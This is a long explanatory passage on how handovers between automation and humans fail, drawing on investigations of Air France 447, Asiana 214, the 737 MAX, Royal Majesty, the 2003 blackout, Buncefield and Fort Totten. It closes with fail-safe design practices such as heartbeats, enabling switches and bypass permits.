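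The crash data also leave out how far people drive with the automation on. A maker with 50 crashes may have a safer system than one with five if its customers drive 100 times as far using it. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report these miles, and in 2020 it classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. The NTSB also found that most cars' crash recorders did not store whether the automation was on. Cars that send detailed data to their makers may therefore appear in the statistics more often than other cars.

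A low number of past crashes is also weak evidence of safety. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Someone reading that list would probably have worried about other drivers, and might not have asked how the software handled a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

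Companies can also keep parts of their reports secret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified the three crashes from US federal filings and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. A report that a system was "engaged" does not show whether it warned the driver, how long before impact it did so, or whether the driver had already overridden it. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether a crash was more like the one in Tempe or the one in Anhui.

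These crashes are also poor evidence on whether a ten-second takeover request works for a Level 3 driver who was allowed to read. The private cars had Level 2 systems, and Uber's was a test vehicle with a paid supervisor. None of the drivers was allowed to stop watching the road, and none received the ten seconds or more of warning that Regulation 157 normally requires.

Such evidence will be slow to arrive, because few people own a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz, one of the first companies to sell a Level 3 system, left it out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026. In China, every system on sale in early 2025 was Level 2 or lower, though TechNode reported that Huawei, GAC and Zeekr hoped to launch Level 3 features as early as that year. The Chinese government approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, on limited routes.

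## What do aircraft and drone accidents show about handover?

Handovers to pilots fail even though pilots practise them in simulators and usually have more time to take over in cruise than drivers do. In the accidents below, the crews misunderstood what the automation was doing or had stopped doing, and the displays did little to make this clear.

| Accident | Who or what had control | What the crew believed | What had changed |
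|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 2009 | A copilot, flying by hand | Unclear; perhaps that the aircraft was too fast | Computers had rejected the airspeed readings and no longer prevented a stall |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | A pilot steered; nothing controlled the speed | The automatic throttle would hold the speed | The throttle had entered a mode that does not control speed |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | The pilots and an automatic trim function, working against each other | Uncertain; the autopilot was off | A false sensor reading had set off the trim function |
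| Predator B drone at Nogales, 2006 | A pilot at a second console | The engine was still running | A lever on that console had cut off the fuel |

### Air France 447: control returns without an explanation

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

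The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot immediately said "I have the controls", so it was clear who was flying. But neither copilot knew why the autopilot had disconnected.

After rejecting the airspeed readings, the flight computers also changed how they responded to the controls. They no longer prevented a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft would stall, which means that the wings lose much of their lift. The computers had detected that the readings disagreed, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. An alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

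The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. In BEA's simulation, an aircraft that received no input would have rolled gradually to one side but hardly changed its altitude. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning that then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the one flying kept raising the nose.

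The stall warning's design made things worse. The computers treat the angle between the wings and the airflow as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the stall warning needs a valid angle. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. As in the greenhouse with the cut sensor cable, a missing signal looked like a sign that conditions were safe.

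The copilots also lost track of who was flying. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the second copilot took priority for his control stick, and the first took it back almost at once. Neither made the standard callout. An A330's two sticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time.

The captain returned about 52 seconds after the first call for him. By then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover. The stall that followed the handover lasted until the aircraft hit the water, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault had cleared within about a minute, with the speed wrong for 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one.

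BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to study a dedicated warning that would show the crew what the computers had detected. BEA also asked for a review of the stall warning at very low speeds and of the *flight director*, a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's display. The bars had disappeared and reappeared by themselves, and at one point indicated a climb. Other recommendations covered training in manual flying at high altitude and in handling surprise, since crews knew the practice exercises in advance.

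### Asiana 214: nobody is controlling the speed

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in good weather hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of its 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how a mode change left the aircraft without speed control.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to a chosen altitude. But he had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below it, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This override switched the automatic throttle to HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where they are and doesn't control the speed.

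The pilot flying was training as a 777 captain. He, his instructor and a third pilot in the cockpit all missed the change to HOLD. An investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said the pilot believed that the throttle would resume controlling the speed after his override. He also expected it to "wake up" if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD.

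At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, exactly right for the approach, but it was still falling. A quick look at the speed would have been reassuring, even though the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100. At 1,200 feet a minute, an aircraft descends 100 feet in five seconds. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash, the instructor called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

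The crew had come close to restoring the speed control by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors during a visual approach and then switching one back on. With the autopilot off, the throttle would have returned to holding 137 knots if both switches had been off at the same time, but they never were. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this effect, so the pilots had no reason to care about the order of the switches.

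Even a highly trained pilot could misunderstand the feature. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, did not understand it when flying a 787, which has a similar throttle. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that the feature was widely known among pilots.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA for better training on throttle modes, a special review of how the 777 controls its speed, and a low-speed alert suited to landings. The aircraft's existing alert was designed for cruise, where a crew has thousands of feet to recover. Close to the ground, an alert has to account for altitude and the seconds that engines need to build up thrust.

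### The 737 MAX: a safety case that relied on a quick diagnosis

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were already flying by hand when an automatic function began to counteract their inputs. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The function, called MCAS, moved the adjustable surface at the tail to push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor's on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight.

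The pilots could stop each movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to recognise the problem as a "runaway stabilizer" and use two cutout switches on the control stand. The Lion Air crew instead countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

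NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines why Boeing had expected pilots to do better. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the controls, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow the procedure they had memorised. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the system's requirements were. Boeing had therefore designed the system on the assumption that the pilots would be an effective fallback.

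Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. In the real flights, that fault also made the control column vibrate to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The vibration began around takeoff, before MCAS acted. By the time the nose went down, the crews were already dealing with several other problems, whereas the simulator pilots had only the nose movement to handle.

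Three crews faced this fault, and each reacted differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew noticed the repeated trimming and used the cutout switches. The captain switched the system back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again, and flew on with manual trim until landing.

The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches. Four months earlier, the FAA had told 737 MAX pilots to set them to cutout in this situation and leave them there. But by then the nose was trimmed so far down that the pilots still had to keep pulling on the control column. Judging by the data, the switches were back on about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots briefly trimmed the nose up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

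The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert a failure can produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It asked the FAA for tested methods of checking such assumptions and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. It noted a similarity to Air France 447, whose crew also received many messages but no diagnosis. BEA's recommendation for a dedicated warning had been closed earlier that year, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

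### Nogales: two consoles, one lever

The Predator B is a large drone that a pilot flies from a ground station. One belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed at night near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. Nobody was hurt.

The station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first while another person operated the camera from the second. According to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, which reposts the official account, the function of the same lever depended on which console was in control. On the flying console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the setting.

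During the flight the first console froze, and the pilot transferred control to the second. The checklist required him to match the levers first, but he didn't. The camera lever on the second console was in the middle position, so when the transfer turned it into a fuel lever, it shut down the engine without anyone touching it. The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but did not know why.

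The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the station. He had 3,571 flying hours, but only 27 on this type, according to the NTSB's brief. The consoles had frozen repeatedly before the accident, and nobody had solved the problem.

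A checklist is weak protection here, because a pilot needs it most when a console has just frozen and he is in a hurry. The station could have compared the lever positions itself and refused the transfer until they matched, or kept the engine running until the pilot deliberately moved the lever. The NTSB asked for changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and for clear engine-failure warnings, ranked by urgency.

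### When a drone loses its control link

After the engine stopped at Nogales, the pilot switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, in which it would climb and fly a planned route until somebody restored contact. But the drone could not climb without its engine. It sank until hills blocked the radio signal, and nobody regained control.

A lost-link procedure sets what a drone does when it stops receiving signals from its pilot, and it usually begins with a timer. Radio links often drop out for a moment, so the drone waits a few seconds before treating the link as lost. Meanwhile it may hover, circle or continue on its course. At 15 metres per second, a drone that continues for ten seconds covers 150 metres.

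If the link doesn't return, the drone follows instructions loaded earlier. It may climb, partly because height can restore the signal, and then fly to a waiting point or back to where it took off. If it still has no contact when its battery or fuel runs low, it lands by itself. The last resort is *flight termination*, which ends the flight at once, for example by stopping the motors and releasing a parachute. This makes sense when the drone is about to leave the area where a crash would be acceptable.

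A planned route lets other people predict where the drone will go, which is why air traffic controllers want one. But the route is based on conditions at the time it was planned. Suppose a surveyor sets a drone to return at a height of 60 metres, and a crew across the road later raises a crane to 75 metres. If the link then fails, the drone will follow its route and may hit the crane. A boat that launches a drone will have moved away from the recorded home point by the time the drone returns. Wind can also turn an easy return flight into one that the battery can't complete.

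The route at Nogales was out of date in another way, because it assumed a working engine. A drone with an outdated route must still go somewhere, unlike the building-site robot, which could discard an expired approval and stand still. Operators can reduce the risk by checking the route before every takeoff and updating it during the flight while the link works. They can also load several landing places and fit sensors that detect obstacles.

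US and European rules leave much of this to the operator or manufacturer. Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers most working drones under 55 pounds. It requires the pilot to check the control link before flight and to make sure that the drone will not be an undue hazard if the pilot loses control for any reason. It sets no waiting time or required manoeuvre after a lost link. A larger drone with a transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to alert US air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. The FAA long relied on individual waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and in August 2025 it proposed a general rule.

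The European Union regulates the drones themselves more directly. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, drones in classes C1 to C3, which include most camera drones above 250 grams, need a "reliable and predictable method" of recovering a lost link. If that fails, they must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Class C4, mainly for model aircraft, may use a much simpler method, such as moving the controls to a fixed position. Class C6, for certain flights beyond the pilot's sight, also needs a way to end the flight that doesn't depend on the automatic flight control.

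"Predictable" behaviour is close to deterministic, but the regulation lets each manufacturer decide what that behaviour is. When the link fails, one drone may hover and another may fly home, so a pilot who changes models has to learn the difference beforehand.

### Autoland: when the machine takes over from the pilot

Control can also pass the other way, from a pilot who may be unconscious to the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, takes full control, chooses an airport, reports its actions to air traffic control and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if it detects signs that the pilot can no longer fly. It keeps control unless a capable pilot switches it off, much like the system that pulls a combat aircraft away from the ground.

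Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver when it lost cabin pressure. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the pressure loss occurred at 23,000 feet and that Autoland activated automatically. It landed the aircraft safely, with no injuries.

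AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, an early report, said the system landed the plane because the pilot could no longer fly. The operator later denied this. According to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025), both pilots remained conscious and capable. They had put on oxygen masks and, after initial confusion, chose to let the system continue while they monitored it, because the flying conditions were difficult.

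The event therefore tested the landing more than the decision to take over. Low cabin pressure is only indirect evidence that a pilot is unconscious, because pilots carry oxygen for this situation. Under UN Regulation 157, the system instead monitors the person, and counts a driver as available only after detecting two separate signs. But a pilot short of oxygen often feels fine while making serious mistakes, and at 23,000 feet has only minutes before losing the ability to act, so a system that waited for clear proof of incapacity might take over too late.

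A false alarm does less harm if the pilot can easily overrule it. On the King Air, the pilots could have switched Autoland off and flown the aircraft themselves. MCAS came back on five seconds after a pilot used the trim switch.

A wrong guess about the pilot can still mislead people outside the aircraft. ABC News's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Controllers who can't reach a pilot can't know whether he is unconscious or awake, wearing a mask and watching the system work. US authorities were still reviewing the event at the end of December 2025. The pilots' decision to leave Autoland on may well have been wise, but we can learn little from one successful landing about how often the system will start when it shouldn't or fail to start when it should.

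### Flying with fewer pilots

Airlines and manufacturers are interested in systems that could replace one of the two pilots on a large airliner. EASA commissioned research on two ways of flying with one pilot at the controls. In *extended minimum crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In *single-pilot operations*, only one pilot is on board. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks of both for EASA on behalf of the Dutch and German aerospace centres.

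AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the research's conclusion that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends any change.

The finding covers existing cockpits, not redesigned ones, and doesn't establish how much more dangerous a single pilot would be. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further and doubts that anyone can ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. It lists workload, fatigue, incapacity, security, and threats that a lone pilot fails to deal with before they lead to errors. IFALPA represents people whose jobs are at stake, but most of these risks are hard to dismiss.

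Air France 447 offers evidence for both sides. Two pilots in the cockpit did not save the aircraft, and a third arrived too late. But the second copilot noticed the climb and repeatedly asked his colleague to descend. BEA judged his instructions imprecise but good enough to manage the situation for the moment. A pilot flying alone would have had nobody to point out the climb. The captain reached the cockpit within a minute of the first call. Under the proposal for the cruise, the human fallback would be a colleague asleep in a bunk, who might need longer than that just to wake up.

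Automation could take over some of the second pilot's work, such as watching for the aircraft leaving its planned altitude. But it would have to do this just after the rest of the automation had failed, perhaps because of the same blocked probes.

### Other crews, same fault

Besides the flight that crashed, BEA studied 13 others on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings during the cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and nine crews received a stall warning. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits.

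BEA found no sign that any of these crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, yet they landed. The Air France 447 crew didn't apply it either, so that omission alone doesn't explain the crash. The clearest difference is that Air France 447 made a long climb, while the other crews mostly kept the aircraft level or descended a little. The crews may also have faced different turbulence and displays.

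On two of the 13 flights in the comparison, a crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong, a danger that the accident alone would not have revealed. In December 2010 EASA told crews to wait until the readings had been consistent with normal flight for 30 seconds before re-engaging it.

These flights can't be used to calculate a success rate, because BEA could study only events for which airlines supplied enough data and left out several others. Many recoveries probably go unreported, as do successful takeovers in cars. If there were 14 known events and one crash, the true share of crashes is probably well below one in 14, but nobody can say how far below.

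Investigators also know how the flight ended, so the important signals stand out to them. To the Asiana crew, HOLD was a small word on a busy display. BEA can describe precisely what the copilots of Air France 447 did, but can only say what they "possibly" or "likely" thought. The recorder did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying.

Choosing a main cause is partly a matter of judgement. For Asiana 214, the NTSB listed four probable causes, all of them actions or omissions by the crew, and put the complexity of the automation among five contributing factors. Boeing said in a statement carried by ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash* that the evidence did not support counting the automation as a factor. The 2019 recommendations on the 737 MAX are based on preliminary accident reports and do not assign a cause.

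A successful handover can prevent a later accident only if the next crew learns from it. After the Lion Air aircraft's last safe flight, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention him reporting the repeated nose-down trimming or the cutout switches that had stopped it. On the next flight, a new crew faced the same false reading.

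## What do accidents in ships, railways and industrial plants show?

Ships, railways and industrial plants often leave people much more time to step in than cars do, but people can't use it unless they know something has failed. In the four accidents below, equipment failed between about two hours and five days before the harm. The people in charge carried on as usual because the displays and alarms they relied on gave them little reason to stop.

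| Accident | What failed, and when | What people relied on | Time from failure to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Satellite positioning, less than an hour after sailing | A map display that showed the ship on its route | About 33.5 hours |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | The control room's alarm software, at about 14:14 | The absence of alarms | Just under two hours |
| Buncefield, 2005 | A tank gauge, at 03:05; a backup switch was already out of action | A steady reading and silent alarms | About two and a half hours until the tank overflowed |
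| Fort Totten, 2009 | Train detection on one section of track | Automatic speed commands | Five days |

### Royal Majesty: 17 miles off course

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose at about 12:52. Apart from a brief recovery shortly after 13:00, the receiver had no usable satellite data for the rest of the voyage.

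The receiver fell back to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. This method doesn't fully account for wind and current, which pushed the ship slowly to the west. When the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next day, it was about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. It had drifted at an average of half a knot, too slowly for anybody on the bridge to feel. The grounding injured nobody but caused about $2 million in damage and $5 million in lost revenue.

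The receiver did signal the fallback. It chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters, and marked its data as invalid. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their watch. They took positions from its small screen every hour and knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

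The autopilot ignored the "invalid" marks because the two devices' manufacturers had made incompatible assumptions. The autopilot's designers assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and that a failed one would send blanks or a frozen position. The receiver's designers assumed that other equipment would check the marks.

The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. The alarm usually sounded when satellite reception was poor, so the officers had learned to trust the alarm. After the cable came loose, the receiver was doing the same calculation as the autopilot with the same compass and speed data. The two positions matched almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound even though satellite reception had failed completely.

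The NTSB calls the officers' reliance on this alarm a *primary/backup inversion*, a term from the automation researchers Wiener and Curry. It means that people stop making the main check and wait for the backup warning instead. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The manual suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

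The crew had plenty of evidence on the bridge that something was wrong. An automatic logger recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots and courses of 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336. A second navigation receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship must have been well over ten miles off its route by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

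At about 19:20 the chief officer passed a buoy that he took for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from that one, which appeared on the radar at the expected time. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its route. Lookouts then reported red lights that should not have been visible from that route, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

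The depth alarm could have prevented the grounding. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still on zero, the setting for harbours. Set to three metres, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

A warning would have been most useful at 12:52 on the first day. The NTSB found that a connected external alarm, or a built-in one that somebody had to silence by hand, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left port. They would have had more than a day to fix the loose cable or switch to the other receiver.

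### The 2003 blackout: no alarms, so no problem

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm and logging software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. The operators did not know, because a control room without alarms looks much the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has failed.

According to BTW Media, the grid was within its operating limits shortly before FirstEnergy lost its first major line to a tree at 15:05:41. Two more major lines failed within the hour. Each failure pushed more current through the remaining lines, and soon after 16:05 the collapse spread across the region. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the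 blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

If the operators had learned of the failure at 14:14, they would have had 51 minutes before the first of those lines failed. They could have called in more staff and phoned neighbouring companies to check the state of the grid. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. But operators are unlikely to cut off thousands of customers on a hot afternoon without good evidence that it is necessary, and the alarms were supposed to provide much of it.

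Working alarms alone would probably not have prevented the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American electricity industry's reliability body, does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do, including their failure to keep trees away from the lines. This is a fair correction to accounts that blame one piece of software, but by the same reasoning, people were also responsible for an alarm system that could stop without alerting anybody.

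### Buncefield: a level that stopped rising

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, began filling with petrol at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, describes how two layers of protection failed. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, and the control room's screen showed a constant level while petrol kept flowing in. The tank had three alarms for successively higher levels, but all depended on that gauge, so none could sound. Like the officers on the Royal Majesty, the control room staff usually worked by waiting for alarms.

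An independent switch near the top of the tank was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves. It had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The maintenance company's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, a routine test disabled the switch by leaving the lever either in the wrong position or free to fall into it.

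Petrol was spilling from the roof by 05:37. Over the next 24 minutes more than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed the cloud and alerted staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion, making the accident Britain's most costly industrial disaster.

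The gauge's software could have revealed the fault. If an operator entered that a tank was filling, the software would raise an alarm if the level did not rise as expected. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that nobody appears to have set this up correctly for tank 912 that night. An alarm soon after 03:05 would have given the staff about two and a half hours to act. They had little control over the flow in two of the depot's three pipelines, so they might have needed to telephone the pipeline's operators, but a call takes only minutes.

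The gauge had been sticking intermittently since a service in August, and neither the managers nor the contractors had dealt with it effectively. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, pressure on staff had created a culture in which keeping the process running came first.

### Fort Totten and the wrong-side failure

Railway engineers call a fault in signalling equipment a *wrong-side failure* if it creates unsafe conditions, for example by showing that an occupied track is clear. A *right-side failure* stops or delays trains but leaves them safe. Engineers can't prevent every fault, so they try to make sure the likely ones are right-side failures.

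The Washington metro's train detection shows how this works. Equipment at one end of each section of track sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. The received signal powers an electromagnet that lifts the arm of a relay (an electrically operated switch), and a raised arm means the section is clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the arm drops and the control system treats the section as occupied.

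A power cut or a broken wire also stops the signal, so the arm drops and any following train has to stop. The track counts as clear only while the equipment keeps receiving evidence that it is. The metro applied the same rule to its trains, so a train that received no speed command had to stop.

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how a fault got past this design. On 17 June 2009, a crew finished replacing a component on a 738-foot section near Fort Totten station. To make the section work with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent, within its normal range. At that setting, the transmitter's amplifier produced unwanted pulses that leaked through the metal equipment racks into the receiver. Because the real signal drove these pulses, they had the correct frequency and rhythm, and they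 kept the relay's arm up even when a train was on the section.

For the next five days, the equipment detected almost none of the trains that passed. A train on the section lost its speed command and began to slow down, but it rolled on into the next section, where the system detected it again. The operators did not find this unusual, because they often lost speed commands briefly in heavy traffic.

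On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was moving slowly behind another train and entered the section at about 25 mph. It lost its speed command and stopped before reaching the next section. The rule that a train must stop when it receives no speed command had worked as intended, but it left the train standing where the system could not detect it.

Train 112 was running automatically behind it. At 16:56:41 train 112's speed command fell to zero, and it stopped. After 39 seconds it received a new command of 55 mph and accelerated automatically. A curve and some fences hid the stationary train until it was too late to stop. The operator pressed the emergency brake, but train 112 hit the stationary train about 48 seconds after the new command. The collision killed her and eight passengers, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

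The design protected passengers well against a missing signal but poorly against a false one that looked genuine. The system had information that contradicted the false signal, since a train cannot leave one section without entering another. But the part that set the speeds used only the current state of the track and kept no record of where trains had just been.

A separate computer in the control centre tracked the trains. Its faulty data produced more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, so its designers had programmed it to delete any train that went undetected for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. It did raise an alarm when a section wrongly appeared to be clear, but there were about 3,000 of these alarms a week, and the computer deleted each one after a minute if nobody acknowledged it. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

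The fault should have been found on the morning of 17 June, before passenger trains started running. Four years earlier, a similar fault had nearly caused two collisions near Rosslyn station, where the operators stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short of the trains ahead. Records later showed that the track section at Rosslyn had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988. The metro's engineers responded with a better test, in which technicians imitate an axle by laying a wire across the rails in the middle of the section as well as near one end. When investigators tried this at Fort Totten, the equipment detected the wire near one end but not in the middle.

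None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the bulletin that required the new test. On 17 June, the crew noticed and reported that the section kept switching between "clear" and "occupied" with no train on it. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. The crew's supervisor said he would have wanted the section shut down, but that "the mentality now is move trains".

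### Making the failure stop the machine

Machine builders and process engineers have several ways to make a fallback both visible and restrictive. The most basic is to require a signal for the machine to run, as railways do. An emergency-stop button normally opens a circuit that must be closed during operation, so a cut cable also stops the machine. Many plant instruments send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so the control system can distinguish an empty tank, which gives 4 milliamperes, from a broken wire, which gives none.

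The software equivalent is a heartbeat, a message that a program must send at fixed intervals. If FirstEnergy's alarm software had sent one every 30 seconds to a lamp with its own timer and power supply, the lamp could have shown the failure by 14:15. The part of the program that processes alarms has to send the heartbeat, because the rest of the program may still be able to send routine messages after that part fails. A safer method is to send a test alarm through the whole chain every few minutes and check that it reaches the operator's screen.

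Neither method would have caught the stuck gauge at Buncefield, which kept sending a believable value. To detect that kind of fault, the system has to compare the reading with an independent measurement, such as the amount of petrol that has passed through the pipe. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot's check failed because its comparison was not independent.

Robot makers use a *three-position enabling switch* to protect technicians who work close to a moving arm. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, generally requires one on the handheld control unit. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either and an electric shock can make the hand close.

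IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, also covers what happens when the technician squeezes the switch too hard and then relaxes to the middle position. The robot must stay disabled until the technician releases the switch completely. Even when the switch is held correctly, the robot needs a separate command to move.

Under the same standard (2016 edition, amended in 2021), resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only makes a restart possible, and somebody then has to give a start command. Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop button on a packaging line and reaches in to free a jammed box. If a colleague at the other end assumes that somebody bumped the button and releases it, a line that follows this rule stays still.

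A metro could not apply this rule literally, because its trains stop and start for traffic all day. Requiring the operator of train 112 to confirm the restart would probably not have helped either, since she had good reason to expect the train ahead to move off. It would have been better to require evidence that train 214 had reached the next section. That evidence never arrived, so the system would have kept train 112 waiting.

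People sometimes need to switch off, or bypass, a protection, for example to test it or replace a part. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, allows this if the company sets a limit on how long the protection may stay bypassed while the process is running, provides other safeguards in the meantime, and keeps a log. A typical permit names the protection, the reason for the bypass, the person who approved it and the time it ends. A light on the operators' panel usually stays on until then.

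Somebody also has to decide what happens when the time runs out. If the protection comes back automatically, it may shut down the plant while a technician is still working on the sensor. If the bypass continues, the time limit has no effect and the bypass becomes another permissive fallback. A reasonable compromise is to sound an alarm, ask for a new approval from somebody other than the person doing the work, and begin an orderly shutdown if no approval comes.

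A log lists only the bypasses that people know about. At Buncefield, nobody realised that the test lever had disabled the switch, so nobody would have logged it. A spring that returned the lever to its working position, or a warning lamp that lit whenever the lever was out of that position, would have given better protection than a padlock.

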